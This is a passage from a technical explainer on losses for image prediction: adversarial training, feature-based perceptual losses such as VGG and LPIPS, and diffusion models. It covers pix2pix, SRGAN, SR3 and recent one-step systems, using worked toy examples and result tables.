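The adversarial networks score much higher than the plain squared-error and absolute-error networks, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because both adversarial networks had extra fine-tuning on patches of 64 by 64 pixels and the plain networks had none. For the one loss that the table lists both with and without fine-tuning, the fine-tuning added 0.5 dB on the first frame and 1.5 dB on the second. It therefore probably accounts for part of the 3.9 dB difference between the squared-error network and the best one.

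It is odder that the adversarial networks won on PSNR at all. A network that had reached the conditional mean could not lose by several decibels, but the squared-error network fell well short of that mean, since it scored lower than simple copying. The extra terms may have helped training, much as absolute error did for Zhao and colleagues, which would be useful but different from making pictures realistic.

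The sharpness scores are also inconclusive. On the first frame, the score rose from 24.7 with squared error to 25.2 with the adversarial term added. On the second frame, both networks scored 24.2, perhaps because the adversarial network's crisp edges were in the wrong places. The example pictures are better evidence for sharpness.

The simple baselines were also hard to beat. Continuing each pixel's estimated motion from the previous frames scored 31.6 dB, slightly above the best network in the table. That network reached 32.0 dB only after further training on UCF101. In a harder version of the task, smaller networks predicted eight frames at once from the eight before them. The adversarial network scored 21.1 dB on the first predicted frame, while copying the last input frame scored 30.6 dB.

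### Feeding predictions back in

When Mathieu and colleagues fed predicted frames back in as input, the squared-error network lost 5.1 dB between the first frame and the second, while simple copying lost 2.3 dB.

This happens partly because uncertainty accumulates. In the simple model of shifting stripes, suppose each prediction adds an independent uncertainty of one pixel about their position. The variances add, so each step multiplies the remaining contrast by the same factor. Stripes with a period of eight pixels keep 73 percent of their contrast after one frame but only 21 percent after five. For stripes with a period of sixteen pixels, the figures are 93 and 68 percent. The blur thus spreads from fine texture to larger shapes. A real network also receives blurry input frames after being trained on sharp ones, which makes prediction harder.

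An adversarial term penalizes blur at every step, so the errors take another form. When Mathieu and colleagues compared predictions several frames ahead, the adversarial network's frames stayed much sharper than the other networks'. In the long run, they still looked realistic but no longer resembled what had happened in the video.

Mathieu and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler approach, sharpening the blurry frames afterwards with a standard deblurring method. This raised the sharpness scores but lowered the similarity scores, often because the sharpened outlines were in the wrong places.

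### Filling holes

Pathak and colleagues used the same combination for inpainting, with a weight of 0.999 on squared error and 0.001 on the adversarial loss. These weights can't be compared directly with those for video, because the typical sizes of the two terms differ between the systems. Squared error alone produced fillings that lined up well with their surroundings but were blurry, while the adversarial loss alone produced sharp fillings that didn't fit the scene. The joint loss produced fillings that fit the scene and were sharper than those from squared error alone, such as a recognizable window in the blank part of a facade.

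The paper compares the losses only visually. It reports a PSNR only for the joint loss, 17.59 dB on street views of Paris, against 14.70 dB for the better of two methods that paste in a patch from another photograph. These results therefore don't show how much the adversarial term reduced accuracy. Replacing squared error with absolute error made no significant difference, which suggests that predicting medians helped little with holes this large.

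The purely adversarial fillings probably fit poorly because of how the discriminator was designed. When its input showed where the hole had been, it detected fakes from the visible seam at the border, and the generator learned nothing. For central holes, Pathak and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator only the filling, without its surroundings. It could then judge whether the filling looked like part of a photograph, but not whether it matched the rest of the image, so only the pixel term encouraged that match. To strengthen this effect, they made the network also predict a seven-pixel-wide strip overlapping the known surroundings, and gave errors there ten times the usual weight.

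### The pix2pix comparison

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) made a better-controlled comparison in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, which introduced the pix2pix system. They trained the same kind of generator on the same data with different losses. The generator had to turn a street layout, in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or building, into a photograph. The pixel term was absolute error, with a weight of 100, and the adversarial term had a weight of 1.

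To score the results, they ran each generated photograph through a network trained to label real street photographs, and counted the pixels whose labels matched the original layout. In the table, a conditional discriminator receives both the layout and the photograph.

| Training loss | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Absolute error only | 42% |
| Adversarial only, discriminator not conditional | 22% |
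| Adversarial only, conditional discriminator | 57% |
| Absolute error and adversarial, not conditional | 64% |
| Absolute error and adversarial, conditional | 66% |
| Real photographs | 80% |

Absolute error alone gave reasonable but blurry streets. A conditional discriminator alone gave much sharper ones, with visible artifacts that adding absolute error reduced. When the discriminator wasn't shown the layout, it could only check whether a photograph looked real, and the generator produced nearly the same street for every layout. Adding absolute error almost completely fixed this, much as squared error had tied the regions filled in by Pathak and colleagues' network to their surroundings. The score measures whether another network can recognize the objects, which is related to realism but not the same.

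Isola and colleagues also had people judge realism. About 50 online participants per method saw a real and a generated image for one second each and had to pick the fake. Aerial photographs generated from maps fooled them in 0.8 percent of trials when the network trained on absolute error, and in 18.9 percent when the adversarial term was added. For maps generated from aerial photographs, the figures were 2.8 and 6.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Isola and colleagues suggest that small structural errors are more visible in maps because their geometry is rigid.

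The discriminator in pix2pix doesn't judge the picture as a whole. It classifies overlapping patches as real or fake and averages the results, on the reasoning that absolute error already gets the broad layout right and only the fine detail needs a better loss. The size of the patches matters:

| Patch size (pixels) | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 39% |
| 16 × 16 | 65% |
| 70 × 70 | 66% |
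| 286 × 286 (whole image) | 42% |

With patches of a single pixel, the discriminator can check colours but not edges. In one example, training with absolute error produced a grey bus, because a dull colour keeps the expected error low when a bus could be many colours. Adding the single-pixel discriminator made the bus red but no sharper. Patches 16 pixels wide produced sharp images but left a tiled pattern, which 70-pixel patches reduced. The whole-image discriminator did worse, possibly because it was larger and harder to train.

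Absolute error alone did best on the reverse task, labelling a real street photograph. It got 86 percent of the pixels right, compared with 83 when Isola and colleagues added the adversarial term and 74 with the adversarial term alone. The adversarial label maps looked crisp but contained many small objects that weren't in the photograph. A street photograph shows fairly clearly where the road is, so there is little averaging to correct, and rewarding a realistic appearance mostly adds mistakes.

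### Unstable training

Ordinary training lowers one fixed loss, but in adversarial training each network's loss depends on the other's weights, so a step that helps one network can undo the other's progress.

Adversarial training can fail to settle even when each network has only one weight. Suppose the generator changes $\theta$ to lower the product $\theta\varphi$, while the discriminator changes $\varphi$ to raise it. The solution is $\theta = \varphi = 0$, where neither side can gain by changing its own weight. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $\varphi$, and the derivative with respect to $\varphi$ is $\theta$. If the two take turns with steps of 0.1 times the derivative, the weights circle the solution about once every 63 rounds and never settle there, even though each step is correct given the other side's current weight.

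Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one, but their proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the updates act on the distribution itself. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the second assumption as updating both players "directly in function space". Real networks change their outputs only through shared weights, so adjusting one image also alters the others. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, confirms that the classical convergence guarantees fail for neural networks and describes the usual remedies as practical methods rather than exact solvers.

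Many of the remedies keep one network from getting too far ahead of the other. Isola and colleagues halved the discriminator's loss to slow its learning. Pathak and colleagues set the generator's learning rate to ten times the discriminator's, but training still didn't converge when they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the first half of their generator.

### Loss of variety

If the generator trains for too long against a fixed discriminator, its best strategy is to produce the single highest-scoring image every time. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this and called it "the Helvetica scenario". It is now usually called mode collapse.

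In the black-or-white pixel example, the generator can alternate between the two colors indefinitely, without ever producing both at the same stage of training. If it always outputs black, the best discriminator assigns black a 1/3 probability of being real and white a probability of 1, since every white pixel it sees is real. The generator then does best to switch to white, and to switch back once the discriminator has caught up.

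In image prediction, the more common problem is that the generator produces too little variety for a given input. Isola and colleagues fed their generator random noise along with the picture and found that it learned to ignore the noise. They then switched off some of the network's units at random instead, even after training, but the output varied only slightly, and they left the problem open. Pathak and colleagues got better results without noise.

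The combined loss explains much of this. Squared error penalizes any variation in the output, and absolute error usually does too, because it favours the median. The adversarial term can do little to offset this penalty when the discriminator receives only one output per input, rather than a set of them. The network therefore produces a single sharp guess instead of the average. A viewer can't tell which details came from the input and which the network selected from several possibilities.

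### Adversarial terms in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have since become the main method for much of image generation, but they usually need many steps per image. Adversarial loss terms are still common when a network has to produce an image in a single pass.

*Noise-Started One-Step Real-World Super-Resolution via LR-Conditioned SplitMeanFlow and GAN Refinement* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SMFSR, a one-step network trained to imitate a diffusion model that takes 50 steps. It enlarges a picture in 0.22 seconds, compared with 6.36 for an earlier 50-step system on the same hardware. The one-step network got the main structure right but lost fine detail, so a second stage of training added an adversarial loss and another loss from the original diffusion model. In tests on real photographs, adding only the adversarial loss to the reconstruction loss raised CLIPIQA,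 an automatic rating of how good a picture looks, from 0.57 to 0.69. It also increased the outputs' distance from the true images, measured by comparing network features, from 0.27 to 0.35. The finished system had a PSNR of 23.1 dB, against 26.4 for the highest-scoring competitor.

Most one-step methods produce one output per input. SMFSR starts from random noise partly so that it can produce several, but these differ only subtly in local texture. Measured by the same feature distance, two outputs for the same input were about 0.12 apart, a third of their distance from the true image.

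Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *BokehDiff*, trained a one-step network to add blur, giving an entirely sharp photograph the soft background of a portrait taken with a wide aperture. They argue that squared error is too insensitive to blurriness for this job, and that a network trained on it might return the sharp photograph unchanged or blur it too much. Their loss adds an adversarial term, a feature loss and a term for edges.

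The other main use of adversarial training is in image decoders. Many current generators produce a compact code, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a decoder trained on absolute error with weight 1, a feature loss with weight 0.1 and an adversarial loss with weight 0.5, along with a term that makes the decoder's features resemble those of another vision network. Its discriminator is patch-based, as in pix2pix, and a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output helps keep training stable. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) starts with a diffusion-based decoder, then switches to squared error, feature losses and an adversarial loss, partly because diffusion's repeated steps are slow. In such systems, the code already determines most of the picture, so the discriminator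 mainly helps correct texture.

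## Comparing learned features instead of pixels

Like adversarial training, a feature loss uses a second network, but this one has already been trained on another task, usually classifying photographs, and its weights stay fixed. The output and the true image both pass through this network, and the loss compares the values its intermediate layers compute for each. Researchers often call this a perceptual loss.

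### From pixels to activations

The usual second network is VGG, which was trained on ImageNet to name the object in a photograph. Each of its main layers slides a set of small filters across the output of the previous layer and sets negative results to zero. A filter in an early layer might give high values at vertical edges between dark and light areas. Its values across the picture, known as activations, form a grid called a feature map. After every few layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the highest value in each block of four.

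To compute the loss, one runs the true image $x$ through VGG as far as a chosen layer $j$, runs the output $\hat{x}$ through the same layers, and takes the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}} = \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j}\,\lVert \phi_j(\hat{x}) - \phi_j(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the activations at layer $j$, which has $C_j$ feature maps of height $H_j$ and width $W_j$. If $\phi_j$ left the image unchanged, the loss would be the ordinary MSE. Gradients flow back through VGG to the pixels, as they do through a discriminator, and then to the weights of the network being trained.

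The choice of layer determines which differences the loss penalises. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016) searched for images whose activations matched those of a given photograph. When they matched an early layer, the result was usually indistinguishable from the photograph. Matching higher layers preserved the content and overall layout, but not the colours, textures and exact shapes.

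### Stripes shifted by one pixel

Suppose a long row of pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1). A toy feature for this row is the average absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. The differences detect edges, and the averaging discards their positions, roughly as pooling does over short distances.

| Output | Squared pixel error | Feature value | Squared feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
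| The same stripes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain grey | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The shifted stripes have the largest possible pixel error, since every pixel is wrong, but their feature distance is zero. The grey image has a lower pixel error but a larger feature distance. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) used a zebra pattern to make the same point about pixel error.

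The effect also appears in real photographs. In *Super-Resolution with Deep Convolutional Sufficient Statistics*, Bruna, Sprechmann and LeCun (2015) shifted and blurred ten images by varying amounts. They measured the change in the pixels and in the features of a scattering network, which has fixed, hand-designed filters. Pixel error was more sensitive to the shifts and less sensitive to the blur than feature distance was. A real feature map keeps some information about position, so a large shift still increases the feature distance.

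### The first feature losses

Feature losses for image prediction began with these three papers, which appeared within five months of each other. Bruna and colleagues trained a network to predict a sharp image's features from a small version of the image. They then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a rough enlargement until its features matched the prediction. This took about 5 seconds for a 200-by-200-pixel image, compared with 0.1 seconds for an ordinary network.

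Johnson and colleagues moved the feature distance into the training loss, so the finished network needs only one pass per image. They trained two super-resolution networks with the same architecture on the same 10,000 photographs, one using squared pixel error and the other using feature distance at an early layer of VGG. The feature loss gave sharper edges and finer details, such as individual eyelashes, but a lower PSNR. In an eightfold enlargement of a horse and rider, it sharpened their outlines but left the trees behind them diffuse. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the network trained on features might be more sensitive to what the picture shows. This is plausible because VGG was trained to classify objects, but the evidence is a single example.

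Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to minimize a weighted sum of a feature loss, an adversarial loss and squared pixel error. They applied it to autoencoders and to the harder problem of reconstructing a photograph from the activations in AlexNet's deep layers.

### Separating the two changes in SRGAN

SRGAN's large lead over SRResNet in human ratings came from two changes made at once. Ledig and colleagues added a discriminator and replaced squared pixel error with a feature loss. SRGAN's generator has 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input, followed by two layers that each double the width and height. Its loss is the feature distance, rescaled to about the size of the pixel error, plus 0.001 times the adversarial term. Training starts from the trained SRResNet and runs for another 200,000 steps.

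To separate the two changes, they trained the same generator on pixel error and on a feature loss from an early layer of VGG, each with and without the adversarial term. A fifth version, named SRGAN, used a deep layer and the adversarial term. The 26 raters scored all five versions on two test sets, Set5 and Set14, which contain 5 and 14 images. They also scored results for the 100 photographs of BSD100, but not from the three intermediate versions. In total, each person rated 1,128 images in random order. To calibrate their scores, the raters first saw examples of the worst score (images enlarged by copying pixels) and the best (original photographs).

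| Loss | Adversarial term | Set5 PSNR (dB) | Set5 rating | Set14 PSNR (dB) | Set14 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | No | 32.05 | 3.37 | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Early VGG layer | No | 30.51 | 3.46 | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Squared pixel error | Yes | 30.64 | 3.77 | 26.92 | 3.43 |
| Early VGG layer | Yes | 29.84 | 3.78 | 26.44 | 3.57 |
| Deep VGG layer | Yes | 29.40 | 3.58 | 26.02 | 3.72 |
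| Original photographs | – | infinite | 4.32 | infinite | 4.32 |

On Set14, ranking the five networks by PSNR gives the exact reverse of ranking them by their ratings. On Set5, the network with the highest PSNR again has the lowest rating, but the one with the lowest PSNR is only third in the ratings. With only five images in Set5, Ledig and colleagues could not show that any one loss was significantly better than the rest.

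The adversarial term accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to squared error raised the Set14 rating by 0.45 points, whereas switching to the early VGG layer raised it by only 0.17. The drops in PSNR were closer, at 1.6 and 1.3 dB respectively. Together the two changes gained 0.59 points, nearly the sum of their separate effects, so each seems to correct something that the other doesn't. When Ledig and colleagues kept squared error alongside the discriminator, the pictures stayed rather smooth and a few had small artefacts, which they attributed to competition between the two terms.

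The benefit of the deep layer is less certain. The version that used it was significantly better than the others on Set14 but scored lower than the early layer on Set5. Ledig and colleagues speculate that deep features constrain only the picture's content and leave texture to the discriminator. They didn't train a version with the deep layer and no discriminator, so the experiment can't test this. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the version with the early layer and no discriminator had an extra, lightly weighted penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

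### The average moves into feature space

Why does a feature loss alone achieve so little? Training still compares each output with a single true image. The proof for the conditional mean works for any list of numbers, including activations. Write $m_\phi(y) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(x) \mid y]$ for the average features of all the true images that could go with the input $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(\hat{x})\rVert^2 \mid y\big] = \lVert m_\phi(y)-\phi(\hat{x})\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \phi(x)-m_\phi(y)\rVert^2 \mid y\big].$$

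The second term doesn't depend on the output, so the loss is lowest when the output image's features are as close as possible to the average features.

This helps if the candidates differ only in ways that the features ignore. In the toy example, both stripe positions have a feature value of 1, so the average is also 1 and sharp stripes minimize the loss. Now suppose the row is equally likely to be striped or plain grey, perhaps because the input doesn't show whether an animal has stripes there. The average feature value is then 0.5. Full stripes and plain grey each have an expected loss of 0.5, while stripes at half contrast have a loss of 0.25. The network therefore outputs faded stripes, which are less blurry than the plain grey that squared pixel error favours but still match neither possibility.

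Delbracio, Talebi and Milanfar criticize the feature loss of Johnson and colleagues on these grounds in *Projected Distribution Loss for Image Enhancement* (2020). Their alternative ignores where in the picture each activation occurs. It combines the feature maps in several ways, sorts the values of each combination and compares the sorted lists. If a feature has the values 3, 1, 2 in the output and 1, 2, 3 in the true image, comparing them position by position gives a total absolute difference of 4, but the sorted lists are identical. A texture can therefore score well even if its details are in different places. An ordinary pixel term preserves the layout. However, the method still has one target per input, so if the input leaves it unclear whether there is any texture at all, the output would still be a compromise.

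### Images with the same features

The other weakness is that very different images can have the same features. In the toy example, full-contrast stripes two pixels wide (0, 0, 1, 1 and so on) also have a feature value of 0.5. They minimize the loss just as well as the faded stripes, even though neither possible true image contains them.

The deep VGG layer used for SRGAN turns a training square of 96 by 96 pixels into 512 maps of 6 by 6, or 18,432 activations. The square has 27,648 colour values, so the activations can't determine it. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that every natural image shares its features with many unnatural ones, and that minimizing the feature distance alone typically produces fine-grained artefacts.

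They checked this by removing one term at a time from their loss while reconstructing photographs from AlexNet's activations. Without the adversarial term, the pictures were very noisy. Without the feature term, the pictures were sharp but didn't show the objects in the original photographs. Removing the pixel term did the least damage, though it left artefacts at the borders and made training less stable.

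The artefacts depend on what the second network's features leave out. Johnson and colleagues found a faint cross-hatch pattern in their images under magnification. They also adjusted the colours of each finished image to match the low-resolution input. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with AlexNet's features, fine details such as petals and sails were corrupted, perhaps because AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. Features from a network trained to ignore changes of colour produced the wrong colours.

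Some parts of a picture should be blurry. When Bruna and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a bird in front of an out-of-focus background, their method sharpened the background too, and they conceded that a blurred result may be better in such a case. The method also made very fine textures look artificial.

### Fitting the distance to human judgements

People adopted feature losses because the pictures looked good, without much evidence that the distance matched human perception. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements to test this. In most trials, a person saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts and the outputs of real super-resolution, deblurring and colouring programs.

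Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), combines several layers $l$:

$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\lVert a_l \odot \big(\tilde{\phi}_l(x)_{hw} - \tilde{\phi}_l(\hat{x})_{hw}\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The tilde means that the activations at each position $(h,w)$ are scaled to length one, so that only their relative sizes matter. The vector $a_l$ gives each feature map a weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The standard version keeps the network fixed and fits only these weights (1,472 for VGG) to the judgements.

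The table shows how often each measure agreed with people before any such fitting, averaged over six test sets. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| VGG features | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

People disagree with each other so often that even a perfect measure could not match close to 100 percent of their judgements. The learned features closed between a third and a little over half of the gap between squared error and the human score. Fitting the weights on those features to human judgements added only 0.3 to 1.5 points on the outputs of real programs, so most of the benefit was already in the features. Retraining the whole network on the judgements made it worse on those outputs. Networks trained without labels, for instance by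 solving jigsaw puzzles, did about as well as networks trained to classify images, but networks with random weights hardly improved on the older measures.

### Feature losses in 2025 and 2026

VGG and LPIPS are still in use, alongside newer networks such as DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and SigLIP 2, trained partly to match images with captions. Developers nearly always combine losses based on these networks with other losses. Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) tested them on their own in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model to generate pictures from captions, with each loss for the same number of steps. The scores measure how far the generated pictures, as a group, are from real ones, so lower is better.

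| Features | Feature loss alone | With squared pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.8 |
| LPIPS | 158.5 | 48.7 |
| DINOv2 | 3,124.0 | 47.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3,161.2 | 52.6 |
| LILIE | 55.8 | 53.0 |

Three of the four feature losses failed badly on their own but beat plain pixel error when combined with it. The exception is LILIE, the network that Agarwal and colleagues built, which succeeded on its own. Its transformation is invertible, so two different images never have the same features. Its success therefore fits the explanation that shared features cause the other losses to fail. The DINOv2 result needs some caution because the score itself uses DINOv2 features. For DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, the two columns also use slightly different distance formulas.

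*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) describes a generator that turns noise into a picture in one step. Training adds the feature loss LPIPS to a squared-error loss only for examples with little noise, because at high noise levels the network's estimate is too blurry to compare usefully. For generators that produce a compressed code, *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (2026) proposes decoding both the predicted and the true code into images and comparing the images' features. The restoration method in *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) takes the features from its own decoder instead of an outside network.

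Feature losses are still often combined with an adversarial loss, as in the image decoders that add both to a pixel loss. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) merges the two by building the discriminator on fixed DINOv2 features. *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels* (2026) trains an adversarial network that samples several possible images for each input, and adds LPIPS to the loss only for natural images.

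LPIPS is also used as a benchmark score. *Bridging Fidelity-Reality with Controllable One-Step Diffusion for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) reports it next to PSNR and SSIM. Training on LPIPS gives a network an advantage on that score, just as training on MSE does on PSNR, so a good LPIPS result is weaker evidence of quality when LPIPS was part of the loss.

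## Diffusion models: squared error that yields sharp images

Adversarial and feature losses exist because squared error favours the average. Yet diffusion models, which make some of the sharpest generated images, usually use squared error in training. The theorem about the conditional mean applies to them too. Their images are sharp because the network makes a series of estimates instead of producing the finished image in one go. It makes each estimate from a slightly less noisy picture than the last, and only the final estimates have to be sharp.

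### Adding noise and removing it

Ho and Saharia (2021), in *High Fidelity Image Generation Using Diffusion Models*, describe the method as gradually covering a training image with random noise until nothing else is left, and training a network to reverse the process. In super-resolution, a training step starts with an ordinary pair, a true image $x$ and its low-resolution version. The program picks a noise level $s$ at random and adds to every pixel a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$:

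$$y = x + s\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. In this section, $y$ is the noisy image, not the low-resolution input. The network receives $y$, the noise level and the low-resolution image, and outputs a guess $\hat\varepsilon$ of the noise. The loss is the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\rVert^2$.

Guessing the noise amounts to guessing the image, because subtracting the guessed noise from $y$ leaves an estimate $\hat{x} = y - s\hat\varepsilon$. The error of this estimate is $s$ times the error in the noise, so at any given noise level both squared errors are lowest for the same network. By the usual theorem, the best $\hat{x}$ is the conditional mean, the average of all the true images that could have produced this noisy picture and this low-resolution input. (Many versions also shrink the image as they add noise, which changes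 the formulas but not the argument.)

To generate a picture, one starts with pure noise at a high level and lowers the level in steps. At each step the network estimates the clean image, and the program moves the noisy picture part of the way towards this estimate:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s}\,(y-\hat{x}) .$$

Halving the noise level, for example, halves the distance to the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the new picture. Other versions move further and add a little fresh noise each time.

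Technical papers often say the network learns the "score", which is the slope of the log probability density of noisy images. The score equals $(\hat{x}-y)/s^2$, so it points from the noisy image $y$ to the estimated clean image $\hat{x}$, and a network that learns either the score or the estimate also gives the other.

### The black-or-white pixel again

Consider once more a pixel that is black or white with equal probability, this time with black as −1, white as +1 and mid-grey as 0. Gutha, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2026), in *Inverse problems with diffusion models*, explain that the probability of a clean image given a noisy one is proportional to its original probability times a bell curve centred on the noisy image, with standard deviation $s$. For the pixel, white therefore gets the weight $e^{-(y-1)^2/2s^2}$ and black the weight $e^{-(y+1)^2/2s^2}$. After dividing out the common factors,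 these become $e^{y/s^2}$ and $e^{-y/s^2}$, so the conditional mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = \frac{e^{y/s^2}-e^{-y/s^2}}{e^{y/s^2}+e^{-y/s^2}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{s^2}\right).$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 in the middle. The same noisy value can lead to very different estimates, depending on how much noise there is. For $y = 0.5$:

| Noise level $s$ | Probability of white | Best estimate |
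|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 52.8% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Heavy noise leaves almost no information about the pixel in the observation, so the best estimate is almost exactly grey. With light noise, an observed value of 0.5 almost certainly comes from a white pixel.

The next table shows two runs of the generating procedure, one starting from a noisy value of 3 and the other from 0.5. The noise level halves at each step until the last, when it drops to zero.

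| Noise level | First run: noisy value | First run: estimate | Second run: noisy value | Second run: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.998 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Both runs end at white. Starting from −3 or −0.5 would give the same numbers with the signs reversed and end at black. Each estimate in the table is an average over black and white, which is the best possible answer in squared error for its noisy value. The early estimates are slightly lighter than grey, and moving towards them makes white a little more probable at the next step. By the end, the average covers practically one sharp image, so it is sharp too.

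The procedure also gets the proportions right. If white had a probability of 0.6, the estimate would be $\tanh(y/s^2 + 0.20)$, which moves the dividing line between black and white below zero. With enough small steps, 60 percent of the runs would end at white. An adversarial generator can produce only one plausible future for each input without the discriminator detecting it. A diffusion model that did this would have a higher squared error, because its estimates at intermediate noise levels would be wrong.

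### Why stripes come out as stripes

Suppose that $N$ pixels form either a pattern of stripes $v$, with entries of −1 and +1, or its exact negative, each with probability one half. The best estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = v\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{v\cdot y}{s^2}\right),$$

where $v\cdot y$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A single number decides the fate of all the pixels, so the stripes appear together. This is the coordination that was missing when Chen added independent noise to a mean prediction.

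If the true pattern is $v$, this sum is $N$ plus noise of typical size $s\sqrt{N}$, so the signal is $\sqrt{N}/s$ times as large as the noise. A pattern of sixteen pixels becomes clear at four times the noise level at which a single pixel does, and a pattern of ten thousand at a hundred times that level. Because denoising runs from high noise to low, broad shapes settle early and fine texture late. Zhu and colleagues, whose BokehDiff adds lens blur to photographs, note that skipping the first denoising steps better preserves the structure of an existing picture, because in those steps the model would otherwise invent a coarse layout from noise.

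### Why squared error does not remove the noise here

A network trained on squared error learns to ignore random numbers fed to it alongside its input if they are unrelated to the true image, because any variation they cause adds to the loss. Diffusion training mixes the noise with the true image, so the noisy picture contains information about that image. A network that ignored the noisy picture would have to give the same estimate every time. For the pixel, that estimate would be grey, with a squared error of 1. At a noise level of 0.5, the best estimate has a much lower error because the noisy value usually shows the pixel's colour.

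At the highest noise levels, the noisy picture contains almost no information, so the best network ignores it and outputs the conditional mean given the low-resolution input. This is the same blurry image that an ordinary network trained on squared error would produce.

Generation starts from noise that contains no true image, but the network processes it as if it did. It responds to chance patterns in the noise as it would to faint traces of a real image, and later steps build on the result. No loss compares the finished picture with a true one. If training ran the whole chain and scored its final output by squared error against the paired true image, the variety among the pictures would disappear again. Averaging many finished pictures also removes that variety, which is why the averaged samples of Xie and colleagues came so close to the output of a plain squared-error network.

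### SR3 and its squared-error twin

The clearest test is to train one network architecture with and without diffusion. In 2021, Chitwan Saharia and colleagues at Google compared SR3, a diffusion model for super-resolution, with a baseline that had the same architecture but was trained to predict the high-resolution image in a single step, with mean squared error as its loss.

One task was to enlarge faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128, or 64 output pixels for each input pixel. People saw the real photograph next to a model's output and answered, "Which image would you guess is from a camera?" The fool rate is the share of trials in which they picked the output, so 50 percent means they couldn't tell the two apart. SR3 came close to 50 percent on faces, while neither of the rival methods based on adversarial networks, PULSE and FSRGAN, got above 34 percent. On ImageNet photographs enlarged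 from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256, a harder task because the subjects vary so much, Ho and Saharia report 40 percent for SR3, far ahead of the baseline.

The baseline did better on faces when the raters could also see the low-resolution input. This makes sense, because a blurry average usually matches its input well, and raters who can't see the input have only the blur to judge. The fool rate without the input measures only realism, so a sharp photograph of a different person would score very well.

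The comparison with the baseline is more informative than the one with the adversarial methods, because the baseline differs from SR3 in how it was trained and run, while the adversarial systems also had different architectures. Ho and Saharia credit the results partly to large models and carefully chosen changes to the training data. SR3 also runs its network many times per picture, an advantage the baseline lacks.

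An older method, described in *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution* (2017), also produced sharp details by splitting the prediction into steps. It generates an image one pixel at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the pixels already generated. Once it has generated the first black pixel of a stripe, the neighbouring pixels are more likely to be black too. Online workers compared its outputs with real photographs and answered nearly the same question as SR3's raters.

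| Method | Fool rate |
|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 2–4% |
| Adversarial network | 8.5% |
| Pixel by pixel, faces | 11.0% |
| Pixel by pixel, bedrooms | 27.9% |

The rates aren't directly comparable with SR3's because the images and tasks were different, but here too, images from the network trained on squared error fooled people least often. Drawing pixels in sequence is slow because each pixel depends on the ones before it, whereas a diffusion step updates the whole picture at once.

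### Blur returns when the chain is short

Diffusion models need a lot of computation because they run a large network dozens or hundreds of times per picture. In their survey *Diffusion Models, Image Super-Resolution, and Everything*, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues find that diffusion models produce more realistic images than earlier generative methods, but list the amount of computation as one of the main problems, along with shifts in colour.

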